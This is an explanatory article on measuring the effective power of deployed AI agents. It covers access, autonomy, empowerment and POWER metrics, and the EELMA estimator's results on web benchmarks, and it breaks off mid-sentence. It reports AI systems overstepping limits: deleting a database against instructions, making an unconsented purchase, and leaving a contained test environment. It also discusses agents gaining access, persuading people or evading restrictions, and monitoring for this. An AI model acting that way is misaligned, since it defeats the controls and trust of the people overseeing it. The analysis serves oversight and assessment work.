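# Measuring the effective power of an AI system where it is deployed

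## What effective power is, and why capability scores do not measure it

The effective power of an AI system is the range and significance of the outcomes it can bring about where it is deployed, given its access, its resources, its independence and the other actors there. Capability is narrower, covering only what a system can do on a task when it has suitable tools and prompting. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems or a professional examination. Benchmark scores are easy to produce and compare, but they do not show what a particular system could do where it is deployed. This limitation matters more now that many AI systems are agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps and without a person watching each one.

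Suppose a company uses one language model in two ways, without retraining it. As a chat assistant, the model has no tools and can only answer employees' questions in text. As an agent, it can use the company's email account, change code in its repository and make transfers of up to $20,000 from a payment account. If the model solves 80% of the problems in a programming benchmark, that score is the same in both cases, because the benchmark supplies its own problems and tools.

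The chat assistant and the agent have the same benchmark score, but they can bring about different outcomes. Suppose an email claims to come from a supplier and asks for payment into a new bank account. If an employee pastes it into the chat window, the assistant gives advice, perhaps bad advice, and the employee decides what to do. The agent can read the email, change the supplier's record and send $20,000 within a minute. Similarly, faulty code from the chat assistant stays on the screen until a programmer copies it, while the agent can put the same code into the product that customers run.

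### The terms

Capability belongs to the system rather than to its surroundings, and so does propensity, which is how inclined a system is to behave in a certain way when it is able to. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both as dispositions. A disposition is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise: a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. They write the quantity to measure as

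p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the context and the system's own fixed properties θ. To measure a capability, a researcher holds the system constant, makes the task harder in a controlled way (more digits in an arithmetic problem, say) and records how the probability of success falls. To measure a propensity, the researcher varies the incentives instead, for example by framing a harmful act as justified or by adding cues that someone is monitoring. By this standard a benchmark average is a poor measure even of capability, since it merges many sources of difficulty into one number and hides the point at which the system begins to fail.

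To describe effective power in the same notation, we fix the context at the values it has in one real deployment, instead of varying it in a laboratory. We then ask which outcomes v have more than a negligible probability if the system, or someone steering it, attempts them. Suppose v is "$20,000 leaves the company's account and no employee takes part". For the chat assistant, the probability of v is zero whatever θ is, so improving the model will not raise it, but for the agent it may be high even with a mediocre model.

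Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide π into three parts: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what a system is used for and the environment it runs in. A system that transliterates archival documents for an army and one that helps select the army's targets share an environment, but only the targeting system has a high-stakes deployment context. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world, such as a browser, a bank account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a certain way. A system may be able to read a social media site but lack permission to publish there, or have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. Together, the system's tools determine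 its action space, the set of actions they let it take.

Permissions need more care than the definition suggests, because software enforces some of them, while others are only instructions. Stix and colleagues recount two incidents. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's browser agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although it had been trained to seek consent before irreversible actions. No technical barrier prevented either action. A restriction shrinks the action space only if software enforces it. If the restriction exists only in a prompt, its effect depends on the system's propensity to comply. An estimate of effective power therefore has to count actions that the system can take but has been told not to take.

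Finally, autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. It is separate from access. An agent with access to a payment account may still need a manager to approve each transfer, while an agent with access only to a scratch folder may work there unsupervised for a week.

### Ability and "ableness"

Philosophers worked on a similar distinction long before it was applied to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability but understanding French, which is not typically an action, is not. This definition is still ambiguous, because a pianist on a train with no piano can play Chopin in the sense that she has the skill, but not in the sense that she could do it there.

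The political theorist Peter Morriss gave the two senses separate names in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). "Ability" is what a person can do under suitable conditions. "Ableness" is what the person can do under actual conditions, with the resources and opportunities available. The pianist on the train still has the ability to play, but not the ableness. A benchmark provides suitable conditions by design, so it measures something close to ability, while effective power is a kind of ableness.

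Morriss also warned against the "vehicle fallacy" of reducing power to the resources that give rise to it, as when someone judges a country's power by its number of tanks. Dowding, who considers the distinction between ability and ableness important, replies that this is not a fallacy if resources are measured correctly. The dispute matters for AI agents because the easiest thing to record about an agent is its list of tools. A payment account adds little to the power of a system that cannot fill in the bank's form, or whose bank holds every unusual transfer for inspection. If Dowding is right, an inventory of resources can still measure power, but it must account for facts like these, which a simple count of tools does not.

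In her work on justice, Martha Nussbaum draws a similar distinction. *Creating Capabilities* (2011) separates internal capabilities, the traits and skills a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which are those skills together with the social, political and economic conditions in which the person can choose to use them. Many societies educate people well enough to speak on politics and then punish them for doing so, which leaves them with the internal capability but not the combined one. "Capability" in AI research is closest to Nussbaum's internal capability, while effective power resembles her combined capability. She asks what a just society owes its members and wants combined capabilities to grow, whereas people who assess an AI system often want to know how to keep its power small. A combined capability includes an internal one, so conditions alone are never enough. Effective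 power likewise requires both competence and access, and a system that lacks either has almost none.

### Capability and power in writing on AI

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases much of its argument on separating capability from power. They consider "intelligence" too vague a term for analysing the effects of AI and use these two terms instead, defining power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They give the example of humans, who differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can now alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology.

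They then divide the worry about advanced AI into two steps. Growing capability may give AI systems more power, and growing power may lead to a loss of human control. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment, which means making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that people can keep even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, through access controls, monitoring, fail-safes and other ordinary engineering methods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later commentary on their essay, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

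The distinction does not depend on that optimism, because even someone who expects AI systems to break through every external limit needs both words to describe how capability turns into power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about people. It argues that outside games, power comes more from the authority and trust that lead other people to cooperate than from strategic reasoning. Games such as Go and Diplomacy can make it seem that the best reasoner wins because they reward strategic reasoning in isolation. The essay's example is Donald Trump, whose power it traces to a government that hundreds of millions of people accept as legitimate.

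Narayanan and Kapoor also describe cases in which test results did not match effects in the field. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test data contained this information, but a hospital that needs the prediction does not yet have it. The validation score therefore overstated what the tool could do. A system can also have more effect than its score would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 applications of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk prediction, and found mostly simple statistical models of a type that is decades old. Such a model would score nothing on any current benchmark of reasoning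 or programming, but it can affect whether a person goes to jail, because an institution uses its output in the decision.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, come closest to turning the idea into a scale. They describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, generality, and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. Their autonomy scale adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars and runs from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates. At A.3, it performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

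Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment. It depends on how much control the agent has over the environment and how consequential that environment is for human life and well-being. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade control in four steps, from observation only to comprehensive impact, and sort environments into three types. In a simulated environment, boundaries are strict and an operator can often reset the system. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human mediation. The degree of control and the type of environment together determine the level of efficacy, from E.0 to E.5.

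An agent that can only observe is at E.0 in any environment. An agent with constrained impact in a simulation is at E.1. Each step towards greater control or towards the physical world adds one level, up to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment. Treating these steps as equal is a strong assumption, since it gives a constrained machine in a factory the same level as an adviser with intermediate influence over people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as heuristics for use before deployment, and accept that the weightings may need adjustment and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. They also mention empowerment, an information-theoretic measure, as one way to quantify an agent's control.

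Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three types of environment leave no natural place for direct action in digital systems, where most agents work today. In the opening example, the company's chat assistant clearly works in a mediated environment, but its agent fits none of the three types, because a bank transfer is not simulated, does not pass through a human intermediary, and does not move a tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel plainly regard such cases as important, because they contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars.

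Even so, the scheme usefully separates autonomy from efficacy. A game-playing program may have autonomy level A.5 inside a simulation without threatening anyone. An agent that controls a power station but waits for an operator's approval at each critical step has low or moderate autonomy and very high efficacy. Effective power depends on both, because an approval step changes which outcomes the system can bring about by itself.

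### Whether capability is a good enough proxy

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions and still hold that capability predicts power well enough for practical purposes. People give more capable systems more access, because a system that makes fewer mistakes earns more when it runs across a whole business with little supervision. More capable systems are also better at gaining access for themselves, whether by finding a software flaw or by persuading someone to open an account. If access rises with capability for both reasons, a laboratory can learn nearly as much about a model's power by testing it once, before release, as by studying every deployment.

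Stix and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on access, but they accept much of this as a forecast. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into higher-stakes settings with broader affordances and permissions. They also think it plausible that future systems will persuade people to grant them more access or will get around their restrictions. This would create what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once a malfunction or misaligned goal triggers it.

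How much the objection proves depends on a quantity that one can write down. Let P be a numerical measure of effective power across many deployments, and let C be the capability score of the model in each. The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, splits the variation in P into two parts:

Var(P) = Var(E[P | C]) + E[Var(P | C)]

The term Var(E[P | C]) is the variation that goes with differences in capability. It will be large if more capable models get more access on average. The term E[Var(P | C)] is the variation among deployments whose models have the same score, which a capability score cannot explain. Capability is a sufficient proxy only if this second term is small.

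A model's effective power is likely to vary widely between deployments, because its access can change while the model stays the same. An administrator who connects a payment account to a company's agent immediately changes what the system can do, without retraining the model or changing its benchmark scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that the profile of one underlying model may "vary hugely" with its environment and the tools that people build onto it. They don't measure this variation, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) attributes it to the harness, the layer of software that connects a model's output to external action. The harness manages credentials, chooses the available tools and decides whether a command executes. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a model may do well on a benchmark while the harness in some deployment grants credentials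 too broadly. The developer who ran the benchmark may never see that harness, because a customer set it up months later.

Capability only partly explains how much access people give an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor's survey of predictive software suggests that institutions in high-stakes fields kept using simple models long after better-performing methods had appeared, mainly because complex models are harder to check for safety. That evidence concerns an older kind of software, so it is a weak guide to how people treat agents. Shi and DiFranzo describe coding agents that edit repositories and browser agents that submit forms, products whose selling point is that the user doesn't have to watch them. Access seems to depend on commercial value, regulation and trust as well as capability, and these differ a great deal between sectors.

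A system's skill at gaining access on its own is a capability that researchers can test, but how much access it gains also depends on its surroundings. A system that is expert at using stolen passwords gains nothing from that skill where it can't reach any passwords. Tests of persuasion have a further weakness, which is that the people being persuaded may have little at stake. In one well-known set of tests that Narayanan and Kapoor examine, those people either risked nothing or stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity. A high score on those tests is weak evidence that a system could persuade a finance manager to hand over control of an account.

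Capability scores are therefore reasonable evidence about the likely growth in what AI systems as a whole can bring about. But they do not show the difference between the company's chat assistant and its agent, which anyone deciding whether to connect the payment account needs to know.

### The components of effective power

An investigator assessing the company's agent would have to examine five things, each by its own method. One is granted access, which is the tools, accounts and permissions that the people deploying a system meant to give it. For the agent, these are the mailbox, the repository and the payment account, and the investigator can identify most of them from configuration files.

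Reachable access is everything the system could come to use by starting from the access it was granted. The repository may contain a forgotten password to the customer database. The mailbox receives password-reset messages from other services, so whoever controls it may control those services too. Nobody at the company decided to grant this further access, and a list of the agent's tools will not include it.

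Resources are the money and computing power that the system can spend or acquire. Under a limit of $20,000 per transfer, an agent with only $30,000 in its account can do less than one that can also earn more money, or rent servers to run more copies of itself.

Independence is the autonomy that the company allows the system in practice, including whether a person approves a transfer before the money moves or reads about it afterwards. Outsiders find this hard to establish. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly showed how the system used tools, but only 6 clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop an action. They chose the documents for their technical detail, so the figures describe what builders publish, not which controls exist.

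The remaining component is the other actors who may help the agent or resist it: employees, customers, banks, regulators and other AI systems. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules halted trading when prices moved too fast. The rules reduced the effect a trading program could have on the market, even if its code stayed the same. Similarly, the agent's order to pay $20,000 to a false supplier is more likely to succeed at a bank that clears it at once than at one that first telephones the company.

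## Mathematical measures of power

Researchers who study artificial agents have proposed two measures of power that give an investigator a number to compare between deployments, which a list of an agent's tools, resources and constraints does not. Empowerment is the amount of influence, in bits, that an agent's actions can have over future states. POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is how well a perfect planner would do from the agent's position, averaged over many possible goals. Both start from a model of the agent's surroundings, with a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

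### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a single measure of an agent's options, whether they come from the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group or the money in a person's bank account. The measure is based on channel capacity, which in information theory is the largest amount of information that a noisy line can carry. The agent's actions are treated as the message that goes in, and the later state of its sensors as the message that comes out. Counting the available actions would not measure the agent's options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

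The calculation begins with entropy, which is the uncertainty about a quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all its values. If N values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one quantity falls when an observer learns another:

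I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's sequence of n actions, S is the state that follows them, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows the actions. The result is large when the later states vary a great deal and the actions account for the variation. Empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

Emp(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

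where r is the present state of the world and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. An agent whose actions change nothing has an empowerment of zero bits.

*Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that if every action has exactly one result, the formula simplifies to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Its example is a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five such actions, but even with no walls in the way they lead to only 61 different squares, so empowerment is at most 5.9 bits.

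When results are uncertain, a standard procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions whose results differ most from the average result, until the score stops changing.

Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that the agent can perceive. By their definition, the ability to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to a person's empowerment if the person never notices the firing, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. This definition suits a theory of animal behaviour better than an audit. An AI agent that sends an email may cause a payment without ever seeing the reply, so an auditor should define S by what happens in the deployment, whether or not the agent can observe it.

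### The company's agent in bits

Suppose the company's agent can at first reliably bring about any of four distinct outcomes. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It then finds a credential that raises the number of outcomes to 32, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Each additional bit means twice as many outcomes.

The company responds with an approval gate that blocks each action with probability one half. A blocked action visibly leaves the state unchanged. If the agent chooses each of the 32 actions with equal probability, an observer starts with 5 bits of uncertainty about its choice. Half the time the action goes through, and its outcome identifies it. The other half, nothing changes and all 5 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2.5 bits, so the observer gains 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 bits. No other distribution over the actions gives a larger gain,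 because the gain is always half the entropy of the choice, and equal probabilities maximize that entropy. The gate has halved the agent's empowerment, but the agent still has more than it had before it found the credential.

The figure is sensitive to how the gate works. If a blocked action produced one of the 32 outcomes at random, instead of visibly doing nothing, empowerment would fall to about 1.6 bits, because an observer could no longer tell which outcomes the agent had intended. If the agent could submit each request twice and repeating a successful request had no further effect, the chance of success would rise to three quarters and empowerment to at least 3.75 bits. An auditor who reports empowerment in bits therefore also has to report the number of steps.

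However, human approvers do not usually block at random. A gate that always stops the 16 most harmful actions and always passes the other 16 leaves 17 distinguishable results, including "nothing happened", or about 4.1 bits (log₂ 17). By this measure, the selective gate restricts the system much less than the random one, although most companies would prefer the selective gate.

Unreliable agents lower empowerment, as an unreliable gate does. *Learning to Choose* (2026) applies empowerment to chains of AI agents where each agent's output is the next one's input. If any agent in the chain misreads or ignores what it receives, the first agent's choice no longer determines the result, and empowerment falls even if that choice was good.

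### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. Their definition is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent is in state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the largest total discounted reward that any policy (a rule that selects an action in each state) could collect from s under the goal R. E is the average over goals drawn from a distribution D, which the analyst chooses. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step, so the figure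 does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

A simple choice of D gives every state an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in a dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such draw. If it can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it can pick the better of two draws, and its POWER is 2/3. In general, an agent that can immediately move to any one of n lasting outcomes has a POWER of n/(n + 1). The POWER of the company's agent would rise from 0.80 with four outcomes to 0.97 with 32. POWER cannot exceed the average reward of the best state, so each further option adds less, whereas each doubling of outcomes adds one bit of empowerment.

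The approval gate also affects the two measures differently. If the agent can resubmit its request until it is approved, the random gate only delays it. Under the same assumptions, the agent's POWER falls from 0.97 to about 0.81 when γ is 0.5, but barely falls when γ is close to 1. Such a gate does little to restrain a patient agent, but a one-step calculation of empowerment would not show this.

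Turner and colleagues consider POWER the better measure partly because empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. They describe a small world where empowerment alternates between two values as the number of steps increases, so it never converges. They also compare two worlds that have the same empowerment for any number of steps, although the agent can choose an early state and a late state independently in only one of them. They accept that a version of empowerment defined over whole trajectories might handle these cases.

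POWER has a corresponding weakness because it depends on D. If the only goal in the distribution is to stay in a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER possible. Turner and colleagues respond with a theorem that holds for every bounded distribution. They form every variant of a distribution that results from exchanging which states receive which rewards. If the options at state s include a copy of the options at another state, then s has more POWER than the other state in at least as many variants as it has less. An analyst can therefore rank some positions without choosing a set of goals, but can't measure how much more powerful one position is than another.

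A deeper problem is that POWER assumes the agent follows the best possible policy. It would credit someone buying a lottery ticket with the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket, even though the buyer doesn't know which ticket that is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final states, and the agent can reach each of two of them only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that has learned everything except the two rare actions scores 3/4, and one with complete knowledge scores 5/6.

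The lottery problem affects the worked example because an agent at a login form can type any string, including the correct password. If the definition of empowerment is taken literally, the administrator's account is among the outcomes the agent can reach, even if it doesn't know the password. The credential raised the agent's empowerment from 2 bits to 5 only because the example left out actions that the agent could select only by luck, and an auditor has to exclude those actions explicitly.

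### Trivial files and bank accounts

An agent that can create any one of 32 empty files has 5 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent that can empty any one of 32 bank accounts. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a universal measure, so they deliberately ignored usefulness. By their measure, an animal in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash its own eyes can see, whether or not the flash does it any good. This is a serious flaw for assessing an AI system, because effective power depends on the significance of outcomes as well as their number. POWER has the same flaw if D treats all states alike, and is 0.97 for both the files and the bank accounts.

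Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that the count can mislead badly. They imagine a person with one of four goals and a robot that controls which parts of the environment respond to the person. In one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but the switches don't affect any goal and all four goals are out of reach. Over three steps, this gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can attain any of the goals. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, so there are 13 possible histories and empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, where the person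 can't attain any goal. Adding more switches can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

One remedy is to change what counts as a different state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor", a mathematical filter that selects which parts of the state to include. If the sensor includes only account balances, the 32 files become indistinguishable and score zero bits, while the 32 accounts still score 5 bits.

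Another remedy is to count goals directly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt a measure called individual power, which Heitzig and Potham proposed earlier in 2026:

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the agent would attain goal g if it tried, possibly discounted for delay, and the sum runs over a list of candidate goals. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals that the agent can attain reliably. If the only goals on the list are emptying each bank account, an agent that would be certain to empty any account it tried to scores 5 bits. An agent that can only create files can't attain any goal on the list, so its score is negative infinity.

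Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high score of this kind guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees that the agent can attain anything on the list. Their result is a reason to measure attainment where the important outcomes are known. But the assessor must write the list, and the score will not include harmful outcomes that nobody thought of. Empowerment covers unforeseen outcomes because it does not distinguish between outcomes.

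### An agent's position and its behaviour

Channel capacity describes the position an agent occupies. The maximum in the formula is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent actually chooses them. A technical note in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that empowerment depends on a state, the dynamics of the environment and the set of actions, not on the agent's policy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats it as a property of the interface between agent and environment. Two models in the same deployment, with the same tools and permissions, therefore have the same capacity.

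Effective empowerment is the same mutual information, calculated with the agent's actual action probabilities instead of the ones that maximize it. It therefore can't exceed capacity for the same states and time span. If the company's agent can bring about 32 outcomes but only ever chooses among the original four, its capacity is 5 bits and its effective empowerment is at most 2 bits.

The gap of 3 bits is access that the agent does not use. The agent may lack the skill, its training may discourage it, or its tasks may not require it. The gap matters for an audit because it can close without any change in permissions, for instance when the company switches to a better model. Calculating the gap requires the capacity, and calculating the capacity requires knowing which states the agent could reach. In a real company, those states depend on accounts and credentials, and permission graphs are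 the usual tool for working them out.

A competent agent can still have a large gap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much is available. Reaching full capacity requires choosing actions partly at random, which a purposeful agent has no reason to do.

Effective empowerment can miss dangerous behaviour that is predictable. Suppose an agent sends $20,000 to the same outside account whenever the balance allows it. An observer who knows the balance can already predict the transfer, so seeing it adds no information about the future, and effective empowerment in that situation is zero. Because the measure registers influence only where behaviour varies, an investigator who estimates it from records has to give the agent a wide range of tasks, and the result will depend partly on that range.

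### Estimating empowerment from an agent's transcripts

A researcher can list the states of a maze and count the transitions between them. This is impossible for a language model that browses the web, because a state is a page of text, two differently worded pages may describe the same situation, and few pages recur exactly. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) offers a method for such cases, called EELMA.

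They define effective empowerment as the average, over the states that an agent encounters, of the mutual information between its action and a later state. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Each case contributes the term

log [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

where s is the current state, a is the action and s* is the later state. The ratio compares how likely s* was, given the action, with how likely it was when only the state was known. If the action made no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

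EELMA estimates this ratio by a contrastive method, in which a neural network learns to tell true pairs from false ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect many runs of the agent and extract triples consisting of an observation, the action that followed, and an observation from later in the same run.
2. A pretrained text encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of one situation can end up close together.
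3. A network receives the current observation and a set of candidate futures, of which one is real and the others come from elsewhere in the data. It learns to give the real one the highest score. It learns this task twice, once from the observation alone and once from the observation and the action together.
4. For each triple, EELMA subtracts the score without the action from the score with it. The average difference is the estimate.

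The method therefore measures how much knowing the action helps predict what happens later. It does not use the agent's goals or rewards, and on the web tasks the training added about 5% to the resources needed to collect the runs. But each score contains an error, and the errors may not cancel when EELMA subtracts one score from the other. EELMA's estimates are sometimes negative, which true mutual information never is, so they are better for comparing influence than for measuring its absolute amount.

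Song and colleagues checked the method on two games small enough for direct calculation. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains boxes. Effective empowerment was lowest where fixed boxes shut the agent into two squares, higher where they left an open route, and highest where the agent could push them. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 arrangements of four disks on three rods, arrangements with the disks spread out scored higher than those with all the disks on one rod. The estimates for individual states followed the directly calculated values closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put cases in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite.)

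The researchers then reworded the game descriptions at random. Direct counting failed because it treated each new wording as a new state. EELMA remained accurate in Gridworld. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main results show a small average error for individual states, but an appendix reports that the mean estimate fell to 0.025 bits when the correct value was 0.295. Another language model, asked to judge empowerment from a written definition and transition statistics, did far worse, overestimating it by 10 to 25 times.

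The games also show the difference between position and behaviour. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and legal moves were the same, so capacity had not changed. Letting the agent see its previous three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Agents used a smaller share of the theoretical maximum as the researchers added boxes or disks.

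### Results on websites

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: the software platform GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, a success score that falls as the agent takes more steps. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94 for GitLab, Reddit and shop administration, but there was no relationship for the shop itself. Song and colleagues suggest that shopping tasks depend on reasoning about prices, so agents could move around the site well and still answer wrongly.

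These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each domain compares only four models. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment and the highest reward of the OpenAI models in all three domains where the correlation held, but the order below it was less consistent. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini only 5%, yet GPT-4o-mini had the higher empowerment, at 0.42 bits against 0.39. When Song and colleagues pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation fell to 0.39, though none of the simpler statistics, such as the variety of pages visited, exceeded 0.16. The lower pooled correlation means that scores from different environments can't be compared reliably, which an auditor would often want to do.

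The theoretical case for expecting any correlation depends on strong assumptions. Song and colleagues adapt a proof that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, that every state remains reachable, and that the agent favours actions in proportion to an exponential function of their expected reward. The first assumption treats files and bank accounts alike. The second fails wherever an action is irreversible, as a bank transfer may be.

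### The login experiment

The most relevant experiment for an audit concerns an agent that gains access during its work. Song and colleagues changed the shop's administration site so that the agent started logged out and had to find a username and password on another page and type them in before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

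EELMA's average estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. The difference came mainly from the password. Valid passwords scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112, while the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant. This makes sense, since a correct username gives no access without the right password. The benchmark gave no reward for either step, so a measure of task success would not have identified the login as important.

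Song and colleagues propose that monitors could use such scores to notice when an agent takes control of a restricted area, without a predefined list of forbidden actions. The experiment only partly supports this, because it reports a difference between averages, not how often a monitor would raise a false alarm or miss a real login. It also does not test whether agents break in, since the printed WebArena prompt template tells the agent where to find the passwords. Finally, the score does not measure how much the login made possible. In the worked example, a credential added 3 bits because it multiplied the outcomes by eight, but nobody could infer the contents of the administration panel from 0.154 bits.

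### Where the estimates fail

Song and colleagues also ran EELMA with three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. In the airline domain, where the agents passed 28% to 34% of tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In the retail domain, where they passed only 3% to 7%, it fell as model size rose. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool calls, which produced many kinds of error message. Because each action predicted its result, EELMA counted this as influence. This is the problem of the trivial files in a real system, since the agent could reliably control which error appeared.

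In WebArena's Reddit domain, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly on the tasks but scored about as high on the measure as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs it had left the test site, most often for the real Reddit, and the variety of outside pages raised its score. Song and colleagues treat this as an artificial inflation, which is fair if the purpose is to predict success on the benchmark. As a measure of effective power, however, the higher score was partly correct, because the agent could reach the public internet from an environment that was supposed to contain it. A success rate alone would not have revealed that access.

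EELMA also does not capture influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the company's agent loses its payment account but persuades a manager to make the transfer. Its transcript may show only a sent email, and the payment happens in a system the transcript does not cover. A record that also covered that system would help, but the result would still depend on the manager's judgement. Voting-power indices, which measure how often one participant's choice settles a joint decision, are better suited to that situation.

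All these results concern older models. Most of the models that Song and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and none of the OpenAI models completed more than 18% of the tasks in any WebArena domain. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable, and no EELMA measurements of them appear to have been published. The correlation with success may not hold for them. It failed on the retail tasks, where all agents did badly, and it could also weaken when all agents do well, because their success rates would differ little.

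*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour but replaces single actions with skills (longer patterns of behaviour). This could suit software agents, because a single click rarely matters by itself. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the measure to train assistants that increase a person's influence.

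Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that investigators could calculate from the logs of a deployed system. It requires a list of N possible goals and a record of which goal the user was pursuing in each stretch of the log. Let P be the proportion of stretches in which the user attained that goal, and K the average number of listed goals that came true in a stretch, intended or not. K/N is then the success rate that chance alone would produce. The formula

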